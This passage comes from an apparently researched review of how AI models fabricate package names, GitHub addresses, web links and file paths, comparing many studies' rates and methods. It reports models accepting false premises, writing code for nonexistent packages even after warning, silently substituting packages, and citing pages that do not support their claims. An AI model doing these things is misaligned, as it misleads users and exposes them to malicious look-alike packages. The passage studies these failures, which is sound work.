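For the fourth version, Churilov looked up the candidate names directly in PyPI and npm, using two methods, and repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if every lookup showed it was missing. The name of an existing package still counted as invented if someone had created the package only after the model named it.

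Of 7,955 mentions that the earlier versions had counted as invented, 1,592 (20%) dropped out. Added up over the five models, the reasons were:

| Reason for removing the mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that no package registry would accept | 305 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Status could not be settled | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

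More than half of the errors thus came from the difference between install names and import names. The 305 unacceptable names included strings with spaces or line breaks, which nobody could publish or install.

Import names had also wrongly added 26 entries to the list of names shared between models. Models are likely to agree on a name when it is correct, so their agreement is poor evidence that a missing name is an invention. Churilov's correction uses a table of about 1,157 common import names, so it still counts rarer ones as invented, though most of those probably come from only a few of the models.

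The corrections lowered every model's rate by a similar proportion and did not change the main comparisons. Haiku still had the lowest rate per mention, and Python was still worse than JavaScript. A large error in the method can go unnoticed if it affects all the models alike.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of realistic programming problems. Once import names were matched to their packages, the more modern code models had invented almost no packages. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which invented 5.13% of its Python packages in Churilov's larger experiment. The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Everyday tasks call for well-known libraries, while half of Churilov's questions came from the descriptions of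 thousands of packages, many of them more obscure. For common Python work, a rate near zero may be the better guide.

### Other languages and smaller models

Models have less public code to learn from in Rust than in Python or JavaScript. According to Zheng and colleagues, a widely used collection of training code holds about 40 GB of Rust, 190 GB of Python and 480 GB of JavaScript. They gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models and extracted 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages). Of these references, 22.23% were to crates that don't exist, with rates ranging from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. The overall rate drops to roughly 12% without the real modules that the generated code treated as separate packages.

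Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model also tested in Churilov's experiment, where it invented 4.77% of its packages. Even if nearly half of its Rust errors were misused modules, it would still do noticeably worse in Rust. Invented names also have different consequences in Rust, where a project downloads only the crates listed in a separate file. An invented name in the code stops the program from compiling but doesn't by itself download anything.

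Previous research had found that the rate of invented package names depends on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) added Ruby and tested small open models that people run on their own computers. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to list packages that would help with 1,000 tasks in each language. On average, 22% of package mentions were invented for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate, at 16.1%, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the highest, at 47.9%.

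These rates are several times those of Churilov's five models and close to the 2024 average for open models. Only the largest open models have caught up. Part of the difference must again come from asking for lists, because a model can keep adding names after it runs out of real ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B named almost 11 Rust packages per task, and 63.1% of them were invented. The figure falls to 39.8% if every task counts equally, regardless of the length of its list.

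The two studies disagree about whether larger models invent fewer package names. Djire and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one in three families, and the larger model had a much lower rate each time. In the DeepSeek Coder family, the rate fell from 39.2% to 20.9%. Zheng and colleagues found no such trend in Rust code, even between versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Both findings could be right, because Zheng's team counted names in finished programs and Djire's counted names in lists. In the 2024 experiment, the models with the lowest rates also scored best on programming tests.

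Djire and colleagues also found that counting Python's standard-library modules as inventions raised the measured rate of invented names for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. These modules, such as `os` and `json`, come with Python and have no entry on PyPI. The team argues that earlier studies had made this mistake, but Churilov looked for standard-library names among the supposed inventions and found none. Whether this error occurs may depend on how a study collects its names, since a small model asked to list useful packages could easily include `json`.

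Retrieval, a remedy that adds descriptions of real packages to the question, also did less well in their experiment. It lowered the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect a fault in how their system searched npm's packages. Zheng and colleagues found that retrieval made a difference of less than two percentage points in Rust programs.

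### Which models and mistakes the experiments miss

The five models Churilov tested could not search the web or look up a package before answering, so the rates describe what models produce from memory. A coding agent that runs its own install command would get an error for most invented names and could try again.

The questions have been public since January 2025. Newer models may have been trained on them and on discussions of the right packages, which would make the 2026 rates too low. Churilov did not write new questions to test for this. The count also leaves out packages in requirements files and in commands for installers other than pip and npm, so the true number of invented names could be higher.

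The choice of models is another limitation. The newest dates from March 2026, so the results don't cover flagship models released since then. The only OpenAI model was a "mini" model set to minimal reasoning effort, which Churilov chose to save money. It is unclear which DeepSeek model was tested, because the company's service sometimes identified it as a version of V4 during the run. The experiment also left out small models, and their rates in Djire and colleagues' experiment suggest that the 3.6 to 5.0% range is not a reliable estimate for a model running on a laptop.

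The experiments also count misdirected names as correct, including invented names that an attacker has already registered. Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because of such registrations.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own machine, using a classifier that flags both nonexistent packages and existing ones with suspicious records. It flagged 179 of 823 names, or 21.7%. Only about half of these were absent from PyPI, so the rate of fabricated names was closer to 11%. Some of the others probably pointed to the wrong package, but the classifier also flagged `skimage`, the ordinary import name of the image-processing package scikit-image.

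## Tests with planted false names and with recent projects

How often a model names a nonexistent package depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B 300 short Python requests, ranging from routine data processing to requests designed to elicit false package names, and let it try again if a classifier flagged a package name in its first answer as suspicious. In the most routine categories, 0 to 10% of requests still ended with a flagged name, compared with 40 to 73% in the categories most likely to cause errors. Each category had only 5 to 30 requests, and the classifier also flagged some real packages. The contrast between categories is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the model and classifier were the same throughout.

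Some of the bait requests named a package that doesn't exist. Others asked for the newest library for a task, which may not be in a model's training text. Other researchers have studied false names and recent software separately.

### Requests that rest on a false name

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some are for something that theory rules out, such as a compression program that shrinks every file. Others are for code that uses a nonexistent package, function or compiler option. The right response is to point out the problem. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, each a small edit of an impossible request, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. In one control, they replaced an invented Rust crate with a real one, `subtle`.

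Seventeen open models, with 7 to 671 billion parameters, answered every request once, giving 6,137 responses. They went along with 54% of the impossible requests and objected to 31%. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, so they had no general tendency to refuse.

When a request involved plausible but nonexistent software, models with up to 7 billion parameters answered as if it existed 88% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. Dasu and colleagues regard this as a weak trend. They ran the twelve smaller models in compressed form and the five larger ones at full precision, so size was not the only difference. One model, MiniMax-M3, probably accounts for much of the improvement, since it was the only one that resisted these requests. It also reasoned the longest and most often failed to answer, even when the task was solvable. A model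 with 671 billion parameters treated every invented npm package and Rust crate as real.

The gap between the best and worst models was much larger for theoretically impossible requests than for invented software. In the paper's first version, which covered twelve models, the four best went along with 23% of the theoretically impossible requests and the four worst with 82%. When requests involved the most plausible invented software, the four best went along with 87% and the four worst with 98%. Models can learn from textbooks that no program can make every file smaller, but they can't look to textbooks for a list of nonexistent packages.

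The rates also varied with the type of false name. Where the table gives 12 models, the figure comes from the first version:

| What the request contained | Responses that went along with it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented npm package | 94% | 17 |
| Invented Rust crate | 87% | 17 |
| Invented system integration | 86% | 17 |
| Invented build flag (an option for a compiler or build tool) | 85% | 12 |
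| Invented Go package | 70% | 12 |
| Invented PyPI package | 63% | 17 |
| Invented Java interface | 33% | 17 |
| Installation from the wrong ecosystem | 30% | 12 |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% | 12 |

Models usually handled misspellings of real names correctly, either by pointing out the error or by using the correct name without comment. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models react to how suspicious a request looks. An odd spelling makes them more likely to question the name, but a well-formed name for a nonexistent package does not.

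In the first version, they suggested that models do best in the ecosystems that appear most often in their training text. That doesn't explain why npm has the highest rate, because the collection of training code that Zheng and colleagues cite has more than twice as much JavaScript as Python. The kind of name may matter more. One of the invented Java names, `java.util.concurrent.ConstantTimeMap`, would belong to Java's standard library, which has a limited and well-documented set of classes. A model can plausibly identify this one as missing, but it can't have learned every package on npm, where anyone can publish a new one.

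The differences between ecosystems are also uncertain because the test used few names for each one. The npm rate in the first version came from 12 requests and the Rust rate from about 10. Slightly less convincing invented names could have lowered either rate considerably.

Invented build flags usually do less damage than their 85% rate suggests, because most compilers stop with an error when given an unknown option. The user then knows something is wrong, though the chatbot's explanation of the flag may still sound convincing.

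### What the judge counted

A language model judged the responses. Its input included a note explaining why each request was impossible, so judging didn't require knowledge of which packages exist. In the first version, the judge was Claude Opus, and a separate program looked up the imports in saved copies of the package registries as a second test for planted names.

One researcher labelled 138 responses by hand to check the judge. The judge's labels matched the researcher's in 94% of cases for the outcome, but in only 67% for the manner of the response, such as whether it included a warning. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that the note could have biased the judge towards the expected verdict.

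The judge counted more than fabricated identifiers as bad responses. A model failed if it warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway. It also failed if it silently replaced the invented package with a real one, even though the resulting code might contain no false name. The rates therefore measure how often models accept a false premise, which is somewhat more often than they write a false name.

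About two thirds of the bad responses contained no caveat. In the first version, 67% had none, 20% included a warning and 12% changed the task without saying so. These shares are less certain than the overall rates because they depend on the judgment on which agreement was only 67%.

Warnings accompanied 43% of the bad responses from the three best models in the first version, but only 4% of those from the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues infer from this that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to stop because of it. A user who copies the code without reading the surrounding text would miss the warning.

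Looking up the names wouldn't catch every bad response either. Across the whole test, 43% of the bad responses used only real code but made false claims in the comments or explanation, for example that a program achieves something mathematically impossible.

### Why the rates don't apply to ordinary questions

In Churilov's experiment with ordinary programming questions, between 3.6 and 5.0% of the package names that models mentioned were invented. The 61% and 88% here don't show that the problem is more than ten times worse, because the user supplies the false name and the model only has to accept it, while Churilov's models had to come up with one themselves. Churilov's rates are also per mention, while these are per response.

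DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.80% of the packages it named in Churilov's experiment. It is apparently also the 671-billion-parameter model that accepted every invented npm package and crate in this one. The results can both be right, because Churilov's experiment measured how often the model invents names itself, while this one measured how often it accepts false names it is given.

The effect on everyday use depends on how often people ask about software that doesn't exist, which neither experiment measured. If 1% of questions contained a false name and a model answered 61% of them as if the software existed, about 0.6% of all answers would be bad for this reason. The share of such questions may well be higher in specialised work, where people half-remember the names of tools or find them in old notes. False names can also come from another chatbot. An examiner who asks one model to recommend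 a tool and a second model how to use it may unknowingly give the second a false name, so confident instructions from the second model are not evidence that the tool exists.

The solvable controls are closer to ordinary use. In the first version, models fabricated something in 5% of their responses to the controls. The rate was 0 to 2% for the best models and 14% for the worst, CodeLlama 7B. Models that did worse on the controls also tended to do worse on the impossible requests (a correlation of 0.81), so accepting false names seems to be related to a more general tendency to make things up.

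All 17 models were open, so the results may not apply to closed ones such as GPT or Claude. A benchmark from Arena, a website that compares chatbots, suggests that closed models differ widely. Its 100 nonsensical questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. DeepSeek V3.2 rejected 13%.

These questions don't test whether a model notices a nonexistent package, and a model could be good at spotting incoherent reasoning without knowing what is on npm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Still, a gap that wide makes it risky to assume a closed model would do as badly as the open ones, or better.

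### How wording changes the response

Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten everyday frames, such as a quick question or a task from a manager. The rate of bad responses differed by 21 percentage points between frames. In the first version, models gave bad responses most often when the user wanted an example for internal documentation (69%) or was modernising a service (68%), and least often when the user asked a quick question (52%) or was learning the language (51%).

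Pressure seemed to matter less, since the rate was 59% with a deadline and 61% with a request from a technical lead. Dasu and colleagues think that models accept a premise when the request sounds like work somebody has already approved, and are more likely to examine it when it comes as a question.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each request appeared in only one frame, so some frames may have received harder requests than others. In the first version, the estimated gap between the documentation frame and the two question frames was 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 31.

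A user can also ask the model to correct mistakes in the question. *XYBench* (2026) gave models Stack Overflow questions that contain a misconception and added a sentence asking them to correct the request if necessary. The share of answers that identified the misconception rose by 18% to 47% for the five models tested this way, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models improved less at solving the user's actual problem. Most misconceptions on Stack Overflow are not false names, so the same sentence may help less when a question mentions an invented package.

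Rewording a question or asking a different model helps only to a limited extent. One in eight of the impossible requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, so when a name is convincing enough, a second model is likely to accept it too.

### Owners of recent GitHub projects

A model can give the wrong address for a real project even when the user names the project correctly, because the model has to supply the rest of the address. On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, an address contains both the project's name and the owner's account name, such as `python` in `python/cpython`.

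In 2026 a group of security researchers tested whether models can identify these owners. They gave six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and asked for the command that downloads ("clones") it. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were popular on GitHub at the time of the test. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The researchers asked each model about each project 100 times, which gave 9,000 answers.

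The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of those about the old ones. No model ever gave the right owner for seven of the ten recent projects. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent projects, but 72.3% of its answers were wrong. Every recent project that a model got right dated from before the end of that model's training data.

Some of the wrong owner names matched no GitHub account and others belonged to real but unrelated accounts, so the 92.4% includes both invented and misdirected addresses. It also includes some placeholders, such as "username", which a person would notice. The prompt also encouraged guessing, because it called for a command rather than whatever information the model had about the project.

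The researchers chose a small and extreme set of projects. Each of the five old ones has more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which puts them among the best-known projects on the site. Models have seen their addresses many times. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a project's age from that of its fame, and we can infer little from it about old projects with a few hundred users. Repeating each question 100 times makes the results for these 15 projects precise but doesn't make the projects more representative.

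Age is probably only part of the explanation. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the packages that coding models named for the language Go, where a package's name is usually its web address. More than half of the GitHub addresses were fabricated, although the paper doesn't separate new packages from older ones. The models had learned that Go packages are often on GitHub but could not reliably give real addresses.

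Newer models will have learned the owners of many projects from 2025, but they will likely have the same difficulty with projects that appear after their training data ends.

### What a web search changed

The six models answered the first set of questions from memory. The researchers then tested Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web before it acts, with three models and five recent projects. They varied the wording of the request and obtained 1,381 usable addresses:

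| | Right address | Wrong address | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searched first | 877 | 62 | 93.4% |
| The agent did not search | 4 | 438 | 0.9% |

The agent decided when to search, so the comparison was not randomised, and the agent could have searched mostly for the easier projects. That can't explain much of the difference, because the models also did very badly on recent projects in the first test, where they couldn't search.

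The agent skipped the search in about a third of these runs, and small changes in wording had a large effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, it searched 99% of the time when told to clone a project, but 2% of the time when asked to print the command for cloning it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched 21% of the time for the first request and 49% for the second. Requests phrased as questions came closest to working for all three models, which fits the result from Dasu's team, but no wording was reliable for every project. An agent that has a search tool may therefore not use it, but a user can check for the search in the agent's record of its actions.

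A search can also find the wrong project. One of the five projects shares its name with others. When told to clone it, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time but still gave the wrong owner in 55% of its answers. The resulting address can be real, so checking that it exists may not catch the mistake. The user has to open the page and see whether it describes the intended software.

### New names and invented names

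A model working from memory has much the same difficulty with a package published last month as with an invented one, because both names can be plausible and its training text may contain nothing about either. It will write instructions for software that doesn't exist if it accepts every plausible name, but if it rejects every unfamiliar name, it will also reject real software that is new.

Dasu's controls, such as `subtle`, are established packages that a model could have learned about in training, so the very low rate of wrongful refusals on them doesn't show that models avoid the second mistake. A fairer test would mix invented names with those of real packages published after the model's training data ended. A model without a search tool would probably do badly on one group or the other.

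Searching could distinguish new projects from invented ones, because a new project has a page to find and an invented one normally doesn't. In the GitHub experiment, a search usually found the right address when the project was real. But that experiment included no invented projects, and Dasu and colleagues tested what models do without looking anything up. Neither experiment shows whether an agent that searches for a planted name and finds nothing will say so, or will choose the most similar real project and continue.

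## Checks of the links that models give

Chatbots sometimes invent links even when they search the web before answering and have real addresses to copy. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten commercial systems with web search and concluded that all of them do this. They estimated that 3.0 to 13.3% of the links were fabricated. Models without a search tool do much worse. Wu and colleagues, in a medical study that Rao's team cites, found that only 40 to 70% of the links from such models were valid.

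### Separating stale links from fabricated ones

Rao and colleagues sort links in two steps. A program first requests each page, presenting itself as an ordinary browser. A link is "non-resolving" if the server doesn't reply or returns any error code except 403 ("forbidden"), which often means only that the site blocks automated visitors.

The program then looks up each link that doesn't resolve in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. It classifies the link as stale if there is a saved copy from any date, and as fabricated if there is none.

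The answers came from a benchmark that Du, Xu and colleagues introduced in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). It consists of 100 research tasks written by specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The other eight were models with an ordinary search tool. Each distinct link counts once, and the rates are percentages of all links:

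| System | Links | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
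| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

The paper gives the total as 53,090 links, but the counts for these ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark, 13 of which the researchers left out. Three of the excluded systems seemed to give only fabricated links, which the researchers took as a sign that these systems hadn't searched the web.

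Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-assisted models. Most of that difference comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search-assisted models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing pages it has opened, while an agent without that restriction may combine the addresses of several pages into a new one. They couldn't inspect either system to check this.

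The number of fabricated links in an answer depends on how many links the model gives as well as on its fabrication rate. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per report, so a report would contain about 15 fabricated ones on average. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which between one and two were fabricated. GPT-4.1 mini had twice the rate of OpenAI's agent but gave only about three links per answer, so at most about one answer in five contained a fabricated link.

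### Newer models and technical fields

Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, which answered specialists' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links were non-resolving: 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives no fabricated rate for this second set. The links came from the record of what each model's search tool had returned, rather than from the text of the answers, so the models could not have invented them. The 8.2% therefore mostly reflects outdated search results and failed requests.

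In engineering and technology, 6.1% of the links did not resolve (2.5% for Gemini, 6.0% for Claude and 7.2% for GPT-5.1). This was the fourth-lowest rate of the 32 fields, which ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. The appendix lists only the ten worst and five best fields, which do not include computing.

An earlier experiment is closer to everyday technical questions. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1 about 105,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They requested the scripts, style sheets and other outside files that the generated code linked to. Depending on the model, 13.3 to 23.3% of these links led to a real site that returned code 404 ("not found"). Another 1.7 to 3.4% had a domain that didn't exist or had lapsed.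 Of the GitHub accounts in the links, 5.8 to 18.0% didn't exist.

Li and Gao describe the missing files as outdated, but they didn't check an archive, so some may never have existed. At least one of the dead domains had once belonged to an image-editing library that still had 433 downloads a week.

The models did worst with plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Each plugin is a GitHub project, and between 70% (GPT-4o mini) and 96% (one of the Llama models) of the plugins the models named couldn't be found. One model attributed 26 plugins to an account that doesn't exist. As in the test with recent GitHub projects, the models had to give each owner's name from memory.

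### Are the rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their fabricated rates conservative lower bounds, but the largest known source of error makes the rates too high. If a real page goes offline before the archive has copied it, the test counts the link as fabricated. They acknowledge this in a footnote but list it among the reasons for a lower bound. They also describe the effect backwards in the methods section. The appendix on limitations, where they call the estimates approximate, is more accurate.

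A simple calculation shows how much gaps in the archive could matter. Let *N* be the share of links that are non-resolving, *S* the share that are stale according to the archive, and *c* the fraction of vanished real pages that the archive holds. Then *S*/*c* is the share of links that were once real, and

fabricated share = *N* − *S*/*c*

Rao's figures assume that *c* is 1. If it were 0.8, the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to 1.9%, and if it were 0.65, the rate would be zero. At 0.65, the two Claude models would also drop to about 0.5% or less, but Gemini's agent would still be at 10.5%. Moderate gaps in the archive therefore can't explain Gemini's high rate, but they might account for most of the lowest rates in the table.

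Nobody has measured *c* for the pages that chatbots cite, and it is probably lower for recent pages than for old ones. Deck and Tameez (2025) reported in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet* that the archive's copies of 100 news home pages fell by 87% between May and October 2025. According to Gizmodo, the archive's director confirmed to them that some of its projects had broken down. Some publishers also block the archive altogether, as the title of *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* indicates. A page that the archive has copied can still appear to be missing, because the Internet Archive says that its limits on frequent requests sometimes block legitimate users. A checking program therefore has to distinguish a refused lookup from one that finds no copy.

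The four GPT models with ordinary search gave about 109 non-resolving links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. Rao and colleagues suggest that the models wrote these addresses without taking them from search results. That may be right, but it is odd that none of the links were classed as stale, when all six of the other systems gave some stale links. OpenAI's search tool often adds a tracking tag, `utm_source=openai`, to the end of a link, and a lookup of the tagged address can miss a copy saved under the plain one. If the researchers didn't strip the tags, they would have counted stale links as fabricated.

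How a test counts failed requests also affects its results. Leaving out links that returned code 403 hides very few dead pages. Rao's team opened a sample of 383 such links in a real browser, and 99.7% led to sites that were clearly operating. The same audit included 110 links that had returned code 429 ("too many requests"), and 99.1% of those pages were live. Of the 65 links that had failed to connect, about a fifth were live, and nearly a third led to working sites that blocked the visit. The main test counts both code 429 and failed connections as non-resolving, except for links to Reddit, which the researchers assumed to be live. A live page elsewhere that failed in either way and had no archived copy would therefore have counted as fabricated.

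Some fabricated links pass the test. Many sites return their home page, or a "not found" message with a success code, for a page that doesn't exist, and the program records either as live. An invented address can also match something in the archive by chance. The test makes errors in both directions, and their size is unknown, so the 3.0 to 13.3% range is an estimate and the true rates could be lower.

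### Lower rates in marketing data

Ahrefs and SE Ranking, two companies that sell search marketing tools, have published much lower rates of broken links. Both have a commercial interest because their customers want to know whether chatbots send visitors to their sites. Ahrefs used its article to announce a feature for finding these broken links.

In *New Study*, Law (2025) ran two tests for Ahrefs on a total of 16 million distinct links. The first test covered links that chatbots had cited, and Law looked up the last known status of each in the database of Ahrefs' web crawler. Of 1.52 million links from ChatGPT, 2.38% had returned code 404, compared with 0.84% of the pages in Google's top 20 results. The rates were 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Microsoft's Copilot. The second test covered links that people had clicked, and the rates were 1.01% for ChatGPT and 0.15%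 for Google.

In *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, a study for SE Ranking, Deda (2025) gave ChatGPT 100,000 prompts and checked the links it gave. Of 145,463 links, 1.22% returned a 404 error, compared with 0.65% for Google's ordinary results and 0.56% for the AI summaries above them. Deda also quotes a count by the marketing specialist Dan Hinckley, in which 3.35% of visits from ChatGPT ended on a missing page.

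Much of the disagreement comes from what each measurement counts:

| Measurement | What it counts | When a link is dead | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, GPT-4o with search | Links in answers to research tasks | Any error except 403, or no reply | 8.8% |
| Law, cited links from ChatGPT | Links already in a crawler database | Last recorded code was 404 | 2.38% |
| Law, clicked links from ChatGPT | Links that someone followed | Page title contains "404" or "not found" | 1.01% |
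| Deda, ChatGPT | Links in answers to search-style questions | Code 404 | 1.22% |
| Hinckley, ChatGPT | Visits | Visitor reached a missing page | 3.35% |

By using its own database, Ahrefs probably missed many fabricated links, because a crawler has little reason to visit a page that never existed. The database lacked 38% of ChatGPT's links, but it also lacked 33% of Google's results, so most of the missing links were probably real but obscure. It lacked more than half of Gemini's links, and Gemini's low figure of 0.86% doesn't cover those. Counting clicks also misses any invented link that nobody followed.

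The questions differed too. Rao's links come from difficult research tasks, where a system has to look beyond popular pages, while Deda used the kind of question people type into a search engine. The age of the answers may also matter. Du and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2025, and pages can disappear after a model writes an answer and before anyone checks its links.

One advantage of the marketing data over Rao's test is that they include a baseline, the share of Google's links that are dead. Search engines also list pages that have since disappeared. If ChatGPT's links decay at the same rate as Google's, ordinary decay accounts for about half of the dead links in Deda's data and a third of those in Law's. The remaining 0.6 to 1.5% of all links would be a rough estimate of fabrication, but neither company checked an archive to see whether those pages had ever existed.

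Both companies also saw chatbots send visitors to addresses on their own sites that had never existed. On Ahrefs' site, these included `/blog/newsletter/`, which is plausible because the company has a blog and a newsletter. SE Ranking found about 70 such addresses in three months, and other websites had linked to around 20 of them. These links could eventually make archive checks less reliable, because a crawler that follows one may save a record of a page that never existed.

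Results for newer models are better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that were given the same web search setup and asked for reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, between 0 and 5.9% of the links failed, counting blocked and paywalled pages as failures. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. The failures include any invented links, except where a site reports a missing page as working, so the commercial models must have invented very few. Two of the three open models had much higher failure rates, 16.1% and 19.2%.

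The instructions in that experiment required a citation format and a minimum amount of searching, so consumer chatbots may do worse. A link checker can also help. Three of the models that Rao and colleagues tested reduced their confirmed dead links to below 1% when they used one.

### Working links that don't support the answer

A link can work without supporting the claim it is attached to. Onweller and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Among the commercial models, the share of supported claims ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The pages were usually on the right subject (81 to 96%), which makes the problem hard to notice. For example, an answer about changing a log's size limit may link to the real manual page for the right command but give an option that isn't on that page.

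The low figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. If several sentences without a citation came before one with a citation, the program treated the link as support for all of them. Any claim on which the judge's verdict was uncertain also counted as a failure. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of the links worked at every setting, so checking only whether they worked would have found few problems. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

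Earlier measurements gave higher rates of support. Du and colleagues found that the cited page supported the statement in 78.0% of cases for OpenAI's deep research agent, 81.4% for Gemini's and 93.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search. In *ReportBench* (2025), which used different tasks, OpenAI's agent scored higher than Gemini's, at 78.9% to 72.9%. Differences of a few points between products therefore seem to depend on the test.

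Du's figures can also be used to check Rao's, because both teams examined the same set of answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Du's team found that 93.7% of citations were supported and Rao's team found that 8.5% of links did not resolve, which adds up to more than 100%. This may be because Du's team counted each statement with its link, so a working page cited for five statements could count five times. Or some pages may have gone offline between the two checks, in which case Rao's rate is higher than a user would have experienced on the day of the answer.

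### Wrong official addresses

A working link can also lead to someone else's site. Netcraft, a company that sells protection against fake websites, tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered or had no active content, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

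Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the model gave it, so its figures don't support its conclusion that the model gave the correct address two thirds of the time. If a model named a bank's real site in nine answers and an invented one in the tenth, half of the domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers. The chance of getting a wrong address from a single question is probably well below a third, at least for large brands. Netcraft found that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global companies.

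Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 37% of 2.1 million addresses from two small models didn't resolve, but it had designed its prompts to make the models invent addresses. Only about a tenth of the failures involved an invented main domain. In the rest, the model had usually added a false page or subdomain to a real domain. An invented domain is more dangerous because a stranger can register it.

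Searching the web doesn't reliably prevent this kind of mistake. Netcraft asked Perplexity, which does this, for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo. The top link led to a convincing imitation on Google's free website service, and the bank's real site appeared further down. The link worked and its domain belonged to Google, so checking that the page existed or that the domain was reputable would not have exposed it.

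Links to software downloads carry the same risk. The domain `putty.org` has long led to a working site about the terminal program PuTTY, but PuTTY's developers have not run it. A user can catch such an error by looking up the official address in an independent source, such as the program's own documentation or its package registry entry.

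## File paths and commands in the logs of coding agents

A coding agent uses the file paths it writes, so each one soon succeeds or fails on a real file system. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next action. The log therefore shows which paths the agent tried and what happened. Most of these paths point to locations inside software projects rather than the system folders that forensic examiners ask about.

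### How often agents assume something false

Shan and colleagues examined logs from SWE-agent, an open-source harness in which models try to fix reported faults in Python projects. From a public collection of 80,036 runs, they kept at most one failed and one successful run for each fault, which left 3,560 failures and 838 successes. A program picked out calls that had ended in certain errors or that the agent's file editor had rejected. Two of the researchers independently compared each call with the state of the project just before it.

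This gave the totals quoted earlier: 9,595 bad calls out of 120,801 (7.9%), with at least one in 43.9% of the runs. The bad calls were of seven types:

| What was wrong | Calls | Share of bad calls | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path given to the file editor | 3,469 | 36.2% | 946 |
| Other file, folder or working directory | 688 | 7.2% | 249 |
| Module or package that could not be imported | 2,346 | 24.5% | 689 |
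| Function, class or other symbol | 1,677 | 17.5% | 471 |
| Malformed call to one of the agent's own tools | 1,220 | 12.7% | 101 |
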